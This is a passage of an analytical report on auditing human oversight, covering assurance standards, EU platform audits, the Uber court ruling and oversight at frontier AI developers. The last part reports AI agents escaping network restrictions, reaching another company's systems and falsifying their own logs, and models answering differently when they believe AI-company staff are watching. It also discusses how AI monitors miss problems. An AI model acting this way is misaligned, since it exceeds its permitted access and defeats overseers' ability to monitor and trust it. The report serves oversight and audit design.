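The standard allows limited assurance to range from slightly more than a trivial gain in confidence to just short of reasonable assurance. A limited engagement may consist mostly of questions to staff and checks on whether the figures look plausible, although an auditor who finds signs of a material misstatement has to investigate further. A supervisor who receives a limited-assurance report should read the summary of the auditor's work before the conclusion.

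The IAASB treats the level of assurance as a professional judgement that auditors can't ordinarily quantify, so neither level corresponds to 95% statistical confidence. The 59 clean records would be one input to that judgement.

An auditor could give reasonable assurance that a catch rate of 5% is correctly stated without judging whether 5% is good enough. To conclude that oversight is adequate, the auditor needs criteria that define "adequate", and ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable at either level of assurance. The EU's platform audits require reasonable assurance but don't set such criteria. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, describes how large audit firms themselves objected that leaving the criteria to auditors would make results harder to compare and might compromise auditors' independence. The benefits office is better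 placed because its plan already contains a pass mark of 80%.

ISAE 3000 lets an auditor give separate conclusions at different levels of assurance. The office could buy reasonable assurance on its counts, which are easy to verify, and limited assurance on its claim that the seeded errors resemble the AI's real ones, which is harder to verify. A cheaper alternative is an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which the auditor performs a fixed list of checks and reports the findings without an overall conclusion. A supervisor that knows which checks it wants may well learn more from those findings than from a vague limited-assurance report.

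### What makes an auditor independent

The office will usually choose and pay its own auditor. Zornetta summarises three limits that EU law places on this relationship for the largest platforms. The auditor may not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, the fee may not depend on the audit's result, and no auditor may serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

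These rules don't bind a benefits office, but they are a sensible minimum. They would rule out the specialist who had just designed the office's seeded cases, since that person would be auditing their own work. A firm that hopes to sell the office training after a bad result has a similar conflict, which a rule about past services wouldn't cover. The rules also let the office replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year. It would be better if the supervisor appointed the auditor, or at least had to approve a change.

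SNAP shows how much money can strain a system in which organisations check themselves. At the time of the 2015 audit, states could earn bonuses for low error rates and pay penalties for high ones, and their own staff did the first round of checks. The inspector general recommended that the government consider having federal staff or an unaffiliated third party do all the checking, as an expert panel had proposed in 1987. The two-tier system is still in place. According to *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026), an analysis of public data from these checks, a law passed in July 2025 requires states to pay large penalties based on the error rate, so their incentive to find fewer errors has probably grown. A supervisor should be wary of fining the benefits office for a low catch rate if the office writes and marks the test.

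Few people know both auditing and benefits law, so an audit will often need an auditor and a benefits specialist. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor must assess whether an outside expert is competent and objective, and must ask about interests and relationships that could bias the expert. The IAASB (2026) amendments on using outside experts apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

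### Access, trade secrets and privacy

An independent auditor who can't see the records is of little use. The Commission's rules require platforms to give auditors access to their data, including personal data, and to their IT systems, test environments, staff and premises, as well as those of their subcontractors. The benefits office should include the same access rights in its contract with the auditor, and in its contract with the AI provider if the provider hosts the logs. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor must normally decline an engagement if they expect the client's restrictions to prevent them from reaching a conclusion.

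Trade secrets are mostly a weak reason for a provider to object to an audit of reviewers, because the auditor needs the recommendations, the review screen and the version numbers, but not the source code or the model itself. If the auditor does need to see a secret, such as the rule that sends some claims to bulk confirmation, they can inspect it on the provider's premises and report what they tested without publishing the rule. EU law similarly requires auditors of platforms to keep the platforms' information confidential, except where this would impair the audit. The office should likewise show its seeded cases to the auditor and publish only a description.

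Claimants' privacy is a more serious concern. To review a claim again, the auditor has to read what the reviewer read, which may include medical letters and bank statements. Blacking out names helps a little, but blacking out the income or the diagnosis would make the second review impossible. The auditor should read the files on the office's premises, on a computer that can't copy or send them, and take away only claim numbers and findings. Sampling also limits the intrusion, because checking 59 records from each group exposes 118 files instead of 12,000. The recomputation exposes no files, and neither does the seeded test, because its claimants are invented.

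The published report can leave out details that the supervisor receives separately. The SNAP inspector general left individual cases and officials' names out of the public report and offered them to the agency privately. This is a reasonable compromise, but the public has to trust that somebody used the private version.

### What a small deployer can afford

Small organisations are at a disadvantage. An office that decides 300 claims a year would still need 54 clean records to support the 5% limit, almost as many as an office that decides 12,000. It also has fewer reviewers, so its catch rate will be less certain however many seeded cases it uses.

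Cost keeps even large organisations from testing everything. DWP has never reviewed some benefits, which make up about 2% of its spending, because it doesn't consider doing so cost-effective. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026) explains that DWP typically borrows the error rate of a similar benefit for these, and reuses the old rate for benefits it measured in earlier years. Sampling covered 91% of spending in that year. A small deployer could test its riskiest decisions every year and the rest in rotation, as long as it labels every old or borrowed figure.

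Some of the work is becoming cheap. Wang and colleagues spent about $140 per paper on AI usage to build their packages, not counting computing hardware or auditing, and a catch rate is far simpler to recompute than a machine-learning experiment. A small office can therefore afford a full method statement and a yearly recomputation. The second review and the fresh test are expensive because they need people who know the work. Several small offices could share an auditor and a pool of seeded cases, or a supervisor could run the tests itself and visit each office every few years at short notice.

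## What audits and a court found when they tested such evidence

Outsiders have tested this kind of evidence most thoroughly in content moderation, where online platforms decide which posts, listings and adverts to remove or restrict. Software makes many of these decisions, and people make or review the rest. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the largest platforms publish figures on both, and outside auditors check them. Platforms must also send a record of each decision to a public Transparency Database, so anyone can compare a company's totals with its individual decisions, which nobody can do with a bank or a hospital.

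The auditors mostly check whether platforms reported what the law requires, not whether moderators catch the software's mistakes. Still, the benefits office would also have to report its figures, with far less money and far fewer staff than the platforms have.

### The first 19 audits

Platforms published the first round of audits in late 2024, and Zornetta studied all 19. Large accounting firms did nearly all of them. EY audited about half, including the services of Apple, Meta and Google, while Deloitte audited four and KPMG three. X chose FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia chose Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm.

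An auditor can test outcomes directly, for example by checking a sample of moderation decisions, or test the company's controls, such as its approval steps and quality checks. Most of these auditors relied mainly on direct tests, possibly because the platforms' controls were still immature. To check the published figures, they typically read documents, interviewed staff and compared samples with internal data. Few systematically compared a platform's report with its entries in the Transparency Database.

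Every audit report except Wikipedia's contained remarks or exceptions. Wikipedia met all 77 duties that applied to it. Booking.com met 33 of its 80 duties and failed 17, and its auditor could not reach a conclusion on the other 30.

These counts are hard to compare because auditors developed their own criteria and platforms could set their own benchmarks. For example, the DSA requires platforms to send their decisions to the database "without undue delay" but doesn't define the phrase. YouTube set itself a limit of four days, and its audit found that 14% of its records arrived later than that. The audit could check this because the limit was definite, but a company that sets its own limit can choose a generous one. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts these benchmarks among the useful disclosures of the first round. That seems right, since outsiders can criticise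 a lenient benchmark only if they know what it is.

X's audit suggests that a favourable opinion can leave errors or gaps in the records undetected. The auditor found that X had complied with the duty to send decisions to the database. But X itself reported 19,828 automated actions for breaches of its terms, and the database contained no X record marked as automated. Zornetta infers that the auditor checked whether X had submitted records, not whether they were accurate or complete.

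### Zalando, LinkedIn and Booking.com

Deloitte audited the fashion retailer Zalando by applying the company's own methods to its own data. It got different numbers from the ones Zalando had published, and concluded that the published report was incorrect. Deloitte could recompute the numbers because Zalando had a method that somebody else could apply. Deloitte also found moderation decisions whose transmission numbers didn't exist in the Transparency Database, and others with no transmission details.

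Zalando's case most clearly illustrates the need for a dated figure with a snapshot of the data behind it, which would show whether Zalando had miscounted or the data had changed after publication.

LinkedIn had no documented list of the steps its data went through before reaching the transparency report, or of the systems involved. Deloitte couldn't design another way to test the figures because the undocumented systems were too complex, so it reached no conclusion. The figures may have been entirely correct, but LinkedIn had no way to demonstrate this. Zalando was arguably better off with a negative finding, because it at least learned there was something to fix.

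Booking.com had kept too little documentation of its controls for Deloitte to rely on those controls. Deloitte also found errors in the number of orders Booking.com had received from national authorities about unsafe or illegal products, and in the breakdown of those orders by country. For account suspensions, Deloitte had so little evidence that it couldn't design a suitable test.

Booking.com had also phased in the function that sends decisions to the Transparency Database between August 2023 and April 2024, so for some kinds of content it sent no record when it first began imposing restrictions. It lacked dated, protected records made at the time of the decision. A company can write a missing method statement in a few weeks, but it can't create these records later because it can no longer observe what its staff did.

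### What platforms disclosed about their moderators

Of these rules, Article 42(2) of the DSA comes closest to human oversight. It requires the largest platforms to describe their moderators' qualifications and language skills, and to report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language. This part of the audits did not cover search engines. Of the other 17 services in Zornetta's study, eight did not fully comply.

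X was the least cooperative and, according to its auditor, "declined to engage in a live discussion on qualifications and linguistic expertise". Booking.com didn't disclose its moderators' qualifications and left out accuracy rates for five languages, and Deloitte considered these omissions serious enough to stop further testing. Amazon organised its figures by national store instead of by language. Meta reported that it had miscalculated its moderator figures in two successive reports.

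Zornetta sees both significant resistance to detailed disclosure and technical difficulty in these results. X's refusal fits the description of resistance, but some of the gaps have more ordinary explanations. Snapchat later explained that it doesn't generally track the language of content, and can't for some types of content.

Even full compliance would reveal little about individual moderators, because a workforce total can hide weak ones, as the benefits office's average hid its two trainees. The missing property is coded reviewers. Publishing a row for each of several thousand moderators would be excessive, but a platform could give its auditor a coded list. It would also help with basic counting. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that X had reported slightly more moderators proficient in English than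 moderators in total.

### Instagram's figures compared with each other

Outsiders can find a lot without access to a company. In *From Reports to Reality*, Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) checked Instagram's first four transparency reports by comparing totals with subtotals inside each report, the reports with other disclosures such as the Transparency Database, and each report with the one before.

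The first report gave 76.3 million content removals in total, but the categories it listed add up to only 4.9 million. The total included "other violations", which may explain the difference of 71.4 million, but a reader couldn't tell what Instagram had removed in more than nine out of ten cases. Much of the difference may have been spam, which had no category in the first report and accounted for 29.6 million removals in the second. By the fourth report, the unexplained remainder had shrunk to about 148,000.

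Instagram's third report listed 18.0 million account terminations, while the database had 12.6 million for the same period. In the fourth period the database had the higher count, with 23.7 million against 18.5 million in the report. Different definitions might explain both gaps, since Instagram's reports refer to "terminations" and its database entries to "restrictions". Forgetting to submit some records would not explain both.

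Total removals fell by 91% across the four reports, from 76.3 million to 6.8 million, and Instagram didn't explain why. Users may have broken the rules less often, or Instagram may have enforced them less or changed how it counted removals. Instagram also didn't explain why the number of reviewers not tied to any language went from 5,400 to 2,500 and then to 4,600 in three successive reports.

Instagram's reports did not use measures fixed in advance. Categories appeared, merged and disappeared between reports. Drugs and firearms, for example, had separate rows in the first three reports but shared one in the fourth. Some of these changes were probably improvements, but without figures under both the old and new definitions, nobody outside the company could follow the trend.

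An inconsistency isn't proof of misconduct, and consistent figures can still be false because Instagram supplies both sets. Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025) accept this limit in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, which proposes automated checks. Software would first recompute each total in a transparency report from the database, which tests only whether the two agree. Regulators or approved researchers would then compare the database with the platform's internal data on the content itself. This second check is much more valuable, but it depends on the platform handing over complete data.

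### Later audits and the common templates

The second round of audits, in 2025, had better results. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services and compares them with the first round. The share of negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6%. For the duty to report on moderators and on accuracy by language, the share fell from about 31% to 14%. But 19 of the 23 services still received a negative opinion overall. KPMG audits some of these platforms itself, so it has an interest in showing that audits lead to improvement.

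Auditors again found published figures that didn't match internal data, as at Zalando, and calculation methods that nobody had documented or verified, as at LinkedIn. Some platforms still didn't report accuracy by language. Zalando's auditor again lacked the evidence to reach an opinion on many duties, and in no case judged the company's controls sufficient to support one.

A better result can also follow a change of auditor. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, had been unusually critical. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X then hired BDO instead of working to carry out FTI's recommendations. In the next round, X received no negative opinion on any individual duty, though its overall opinion was negative because of the European Commission's investigations. The published opinions alone can't show whether X had improved or BDO was more lenient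 than FTI.

Wikipedia moved in the opposite direction, from no negative opinions to the highest share of any service. Part of that increase may come from how KPMG counted. Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied it to every duty in the article.

Results from the 2026 round were still incomplete at the start of December. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected that reasoning, but its finding the year before had evidently not changed what the company did.

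The Commission's common templates can't explain the improvement in 2025. Platforms first published reports using these templates in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Trujillo and colleagues tested those reports for eight social media platforms, using 630 million database records from the second half of 2025. The new machine-readable files let them use software for work that researchers had previously done by hand.

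The templates made the disagreements easier to find, but didn't remove them. These are the numbers of actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, which should be the same in both places:

| Platform | In its transparency report | In the database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| Pinterest | 184.3 million | 168.6 million |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.7 million |
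| YouTube, without adverts | 30.0 million | 0.2 million |
| X | 20.9 million | None |

The figures for Facebook and Pinterest are reasonably close. The other three differ too much for rounding or a few late records to be the cause. X's reports were among the best of the eight and its database entries were the worst, which led Trujillo and colleagues to suspect that separate teams produce them. A template that specifies a table's columns doesn't make two departments count from the same records. YouTube supplied a link to a PDF where the template asked for user numbers.

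On 2 December 2026, platforms, national authorities and the Commission were still discussing the quality of the data and the inconsistencies, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

### "Accuracy" without a usable definition

In their early reports, platforms measured the accuracy of their automated moderation in different ways. Sekwenz and colleagues found that Instagram reported an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4%, while TikTok reported an error rate of 1.4%. These figures can't be compared directly, because an overturn rate depends on which decisions are reviewed, and many users never appeal.

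Davy, a former data scientist at the design company Canva, calls the accuracy information published under the DSA "essentially meaningless" in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. Davy gives an example from late 2024, when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Meta was probably removing more innocent content than before, but outsiders could not calculate how much from these counts.

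As a remedy, Davy proposes that people judge a sample of content against the platform's rules and publish two rates. Precision is the share of removed content that broke the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking content that the system caught, which corresponds to a reviewer's catch rate.

The common templates now require precision and recall as well as accuracy, which addresses part of Davy's criticism. The first results are odd. For user content, YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9%, a precision of 86% and a recall of 0.15%. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% and a recall of 52%.

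Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. Because most content is harmless, software can be highly accurate mainly by leaving that content up, even if its recall is low. If YouTube's three figures describe the same set of content, about 1.1% of that content broke the rules, and the software missed nearly all of that 1.1%. Software that removed nothing would also have been 98.9% accurate.

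The software may really be that poor, but YouTube reported a recall of 99.96% for adverts, so it may well have calculated the two figures differently.

The benefits office would have a similar problem if it reported accuracy. A reviewer who approved every recommendation would be right on 92% of claims. Reviewers who catch 65% of wrong recommendations and reject 10% of correct ones do worse:

0.08 × 0.65 + 0.92 × 0.90 = 0.88

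On this measure, the office would improve by abolishing review. That might be a fair conclusion if every mistake did equal harm, but it would be a bad one if reviewers mostly catch wrongful refusals that leave people without money for rent, while most of their false alarms are small mistakes that are quick to correct.

Accuracy figures need a measure set in advance that specifies the formula, how the platform samples content, and how it decides the right answers. The measure should also require results for each language, because an average dominated by English could hide software that barely works in Maltese. Only Facebook and Instagram reported accuracy for all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

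### What Uber offered as proof of human involvement

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined a different kind of evidence in a judgment of 4 April 2023. Drivers in the United Kingdom and Portugal had sued Uber after it deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, so Uber had good reason to show that people had taken part in the decisions.

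Uber said its software only flagged possible fraud. It said employees in a specialised risk team then investigated, and two of them had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. The Amsterdam District Court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

The Court of Appeal did not accept Uber's evidence of human involvement for some of the drivers. Human involvement has to be meaningful, which requires someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The court held that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber hadn't made clear what qualifications and knowledge these employees had, and they hadn't spoken to the drivers in person. The court ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the automated decisions.

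Uber lost this point because it described a procedure but didn't prove what its staff contributed to these particular decisions. The court didn't need to find that nobody had looked at the cases.

The most important omission from Uber's evidence was a record of each decision that identified the reviewers by code. Uber could have protected its employees' names and still shown, for each driver, which two people decided, what training they had, what they saw and why they agreed with the software. Uber could also have helped its case by showing how often the team cleared drivers whom the software had flagged. If the team had cleared 30 of every 100, its work would have been much harder to call symbolic.

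### Lending, hiring and medicine

The record-keeping failures probably carry over to other fields. A lender can lose track of how it produced a figure, as LinkedIn did, and a hospital can change its categories halfway through the year. Smaller organisations have less money for compliance than the platforms, but they also have fewer systems to document. A bank with one AI system for loans should find it easier to write a method statement than a company that moderates millions of posts a day.

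The error rates from content moderation don't carry over to lending, hiring or medicine. A second moderator can judge the same post against the same rules. A lender finds out whether an applicant would have repaid only if it grants the loan, and an employer never sees how a rejected candidate would have performed. Both can still check whether a reviewer followed the lending or hiring policy, but not whether the policy picked the right people. Medicine falls in between, because a later test or operation sometimes confirms a diagnosis.

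These fields also have no equivalent of the Transparency Database, so an auditor needs another source to check a bank's totals against, such as the letters the bank sent to applicants. A hospital's auditor could use laboratory results or the records of a clinic that later treated the same patients.

The Uber judgment applies most directly to lending and hiring, because the GDPR gives automatic refusals of online credit applications and automated recruitment as examples of solely automated decisions. It matters less in medicine, where a doctor usually makes the decision and the AI only advises. The more common worry there is that the doctor relies too much on the advice, and the court's test of whether a human took part at all wouldn't detect that. The judgment is also one appeal court's assessment of the evidence in one dispute, so it doesn't establish which records would satisfy every court.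 A bank defending a loan refusal should at least be able to produce the file the reviewer saw, the reviewer's reason for agreeing with the software, and the share of similar refusals that its reviewers reverse.

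## Oversight evidence from developers of the most capable AI models

The benefits office can measure its reviewers because they decide thousands of similar claims. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, make far fewer decisions, and each one matters more. A company may decide only a few times a year whether to train a larger model, let its staff and AI agents use a new one, or release it to the public.

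Suppose a developer makes six such decisions in a year and an auditor finds no fault in any of them. Six clean records support a limit of about 39%, by the same method that took 59 clean records to support a 5% limit. If managers stopped one of the six, the stop rate would be 17%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 56%. The decisions also differ so much that a good record on five of them is weak evidence about the sixth.

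However, an auditor can read all six files in full, which nobody could do with 12,000 claims. The auditor can therefore investigate each decision, much as one would an air accident, instead of estimating a catch rate. This means asking what the decision-makers knew, who objected and whether they could still have reversed the decision.

Auditors may still be able to count smaller decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. If a developer classed 200 incidents as minor, a specialist could reclassify a sample without seeing the original classifications, much as the benefits office re-reviews live claims.

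### More work than people can read

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies backed a letter that described their employers as close to fully automating AI research and development. The US think tank IFP assessed the letter and found empirical support for rapid progress in that direction.

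Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got past network restrictions and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It eventually found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. At five minutes per transcript, one person working full-time would have needed almost six years to read them all. If each case appeared in a single transcript, a random sample of 3,000 would have had about an 8% chance of including any of the four.

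Developers therefore need software, including other AI systems, to do much of the first reading. Whether people oversee the agents then depends partly on how much the AI monitor misses. The developer can measure this by adding transcripts with known problems to those the monitor reads. An auditor can repeat this test more exactly than a test of human reviewers, because the same version of the monitor can process the same transcripts again. The developer should separately test whether its staff respond to the alerts, since detecting problems is useless if nobody reads the alerts.

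A second AI model isn't necessarily an independent check. Rosenbacke and colleagues count one model checking another as a single witness. The record should also come from a separate system, because the agents in the OpenAI incident falsified their own activity logs.

### What developers must show or have promised

The US commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's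 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls it industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to two deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

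None of the five commitments includes a measure, a pass mark or a duty to publish the auditor's findings, so they don't require evidence that an outsider can reproduce. Companies also have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, and an auditor who helps write the standards would then be checking their own work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the White House statement calls for controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. A company could make this goal measurable by publishing how many such cases it found and how long each went unnoticed.

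The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Under the code, developers of the most capable models are expected to give the Commission's AI Office a written safety framework and a report on each model, and usually to have independent outsiders evaluate the model. The AI Office can demand access to the model, so it could repeat an evaluation, but the public couldn't.

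California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which the technology news site The Decoder describes as transparency bills, make large developers publish how they manage severe risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a policy proposal with the same title as Amodei's essay, would go further by requiring regular risk reports and regular use of independent evaluators. A published safety framework shows outsiders what a company promised, but it doesn't give them enough information to repeat the tests behind the company's decisions.

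The companies' pledges of access go further in some respects. In September, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's risk teams, with the right to publish. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR will publish its risk assessments. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

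OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, examining training, evaluations and internal use under "scoped rules of access". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. That criticism seems fair, though the four-month pilot may still lead to more access.

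These pledges let a few selected outsiders repeat tests inside the companies, but don't require the companies to make it possible for anyone else to repeat them. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives, would make embedded evaluators mandatory. OpenAI supports it, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

### A name, a date, a number and a tested stop

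In *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026), Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a minimum standard for a developer's public account of who controls its systems. The account must contain four things:

- an identifiable person who owns the decision and can later explain it;
- the date when the arrangement took effect or will take effect;
- a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
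- a stop that someone has used, or tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that neither has happened.

An account that lacks any of these does not count as an answer. Under this standard, "our leadership takes safety seriously" would not qualify, but "we have not yet stopped anything" would.

This account would draw on a record, written before each decision takes effect, of who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone could still undo it. The developer would add the outcome later. The public would read a summary, while the evidence and the challengers' names would go to an independent team inside the company. The paper calls this team a supervisor, although it isn't a public authority. Every AI agent would also have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date.

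The developer would also publish two durations for each new generation of model. The first, time to build, runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second, time to check, is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents were fixed in advance. The review covers the model's new abilities, the tasks people should stop trusting it with and any behaviour the team still can't explain.

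Neither duration has a natural limit, and a review's length doesn't determine its quality, so a developer whose checking takes longer than its building isn't necessarily reckless. It is more useful to ask whether the developer starts the next step with serious findings from the last one unresolved, which the paper calls review debt. The developer would therefore publish in advance what it must complete before taking that step.

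The OpenAI incident suggests that the time from first signal to adequate assessment is also worth publishing. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. One case can't establish a normal delay, but a company can report this time even if it has only one incident a year.

Against the four properties of checkable evidence, the proposal does best on fixing measures in advance:

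| Property | What the proposal includes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-fixed measures | The contents of each review and the conditions for the next step | An outside author, until an independent body exists |
| Dated figures | Start dates for arrangements; timestamps for both durations | The period each count covers and the date of extraction |
| Coded reviewers | Public names for decision owners; challengers' names for the independent team only | Codes that would show whether one person raised every objection |
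| Described method | Published definitions and changes to the counting rules | Public access to the records behind the counts |

An outsider could therefore see whether a developer had changed its rules, but only the independent team could recompute the numbers.

Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that a count of stops should not be treated as a score, because frequent stops may mean vigilant oversight or careless work earlier on. They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative. But a company could inflate that number by recording trivial objections and accepting them, and with six decisions a year, a rise from one change to two means very little. An auditor would learn more from reading the strongest objection in each file and the reply to it.

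Companies can manipulate the durations too, for instance by starting to count building time late or by defining the review so narrowly that it leaves out the hard questions. The paper proposes that the independent team measure both durations. Until that team exists, the developer measures them itself, so the first published numbers are the least reliable.

A stop drill shows that the mechanism works, but not that an executive would use it while a competitor was ahead. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. Naming a decision owner also has a drawback, because people who fear blame may choose whichever decision is easiest to defend. The paper proposes to limit this by judging how people made the decision rather than how it turned out.

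Nobody has tested whether these measures work together at an AI company. The paper lists fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to bank capital rules, but describes them as illustrations, not as evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The basic request is still easy enough to try, since a developer can publish the names, dates and numbers without slowing down or revealing what its models can do.

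### Graded assurance and whether auditors can keep pace

AI company audits vary widely in depth, so a reader needs to know how much an auditor examined. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute has proposed four AI Assurance Levels, each providing more confidence in the findings than the one below it. It recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced part of the field. Its audits would cover internal use of models, information security and how companies make safety decisions, as well as the products they sell.

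Like limited and reasonable assurance, these levels describe the audit, not the safety of the company. A developer could get a bad result from an audit at a higher level, so a supervisor would be wrong to treat "level 2" as a pass. The levels are useful mainly because they make it harder to present a short document review as a thorough inspection.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why audits need this broader scope. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. These tests can miss harm during internal use. Outsiders also can't use them to check human oversight, including whether a company's monitors cover every internal deployment and how staff respond to worrying behaviour.

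It is doubtful that auditors can do all this quickly enough. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of this kind. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors mainly need access to people, because even a million documents can be useless to them. He also argues that every role on the development team needs a counterpart on the audit team. An audit team of six is unlikely to cover every role at a frontier developer.

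AI models make tests harder to repeat. In August 2026, the nonprofit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who they were told they were dealing with. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when told they were dealing with an AI company's employee. Two auditors who present themselves differently could therefore get different results from the same test. The method statement for such a test has to record how the testers presented themselves, which is far less often necessary when testing human reviewers.

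Most of this evidence is expert opinion, and none of it measures how many serious problems an auditor would miss. The two-month delay at OpenAI is more concrete, and it happened to people with full access to their own systems. It's reasonable to conclude that auditing is behind, but nobody can yet measure how far. Developers and auditors could start to measure this by applying the seeded-case method to the audit itself. An outside party would plant a few known faults in a test set of records and count how many the auditors find.

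Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. Bogen also wants measurement standards, ways to report failed checks to people outside the company and a duty to fix what the testers find. The White House accord asks board committees to make sure companies fix problems, but it sets no legal penalty for a board that ignores a finding.

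### When the model and its logs cannot leave the building

Developers have better reasons for secrecy than most deployers do. Anthropic argues that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It proposes letting evaluators see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. This is useful, but readers then have to trust the evaluators' judgement instead of repeating the work.

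The closest substitute for public repetition is for a second team to repeat the work on the developer's premises. That team would receive the first team's method statement and the same model version and logs, but not the results. Anthropic already works with SecureBio, Accenture and METR, so it could ask one evaluator to repeat part of another's assessment. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access.

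Evaluators can also assess secret evidence more easily when they use it to test a precise public claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims and report publicly. If a developer claims that its monitoring covers every internal deployment of its newest model, an evaluator could compare the monitor's list with the company's computing records, much as the benefits office compares its log with the printing contractor's. A single deployment missing from the monitor's list would disprove the claim, and the evaluator could report this without publishing either list.

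Limits on what evaluators may publish matter as much as their access. Amodei's proposal allows Anthropic to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks reserving any right to redact gives up too much. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, expects redactions to become a political and commercial question. Some redaction is probably unavoidable, since a public description of a security weakness could help someone exploit it, but the company shouldn't make the final decision on which findings qualify for redaction.

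Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the existence of a decision record should never be secret, even when its contents are, and that any omission should have a stated reason and time limit. Evaluators could publish the number of redactions and the reason for each. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work. If evaluators said they couldn't see internal deployments, for example, readers would know not to treat their silence about those deployments as reassuring.

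The developer can make a later check possible by giving a public authority a hash of each decision file before acting. If an accident or a court case later exposed the file, investigators could use the hash to confirm that the company hadn't rewritten the warnings it received.

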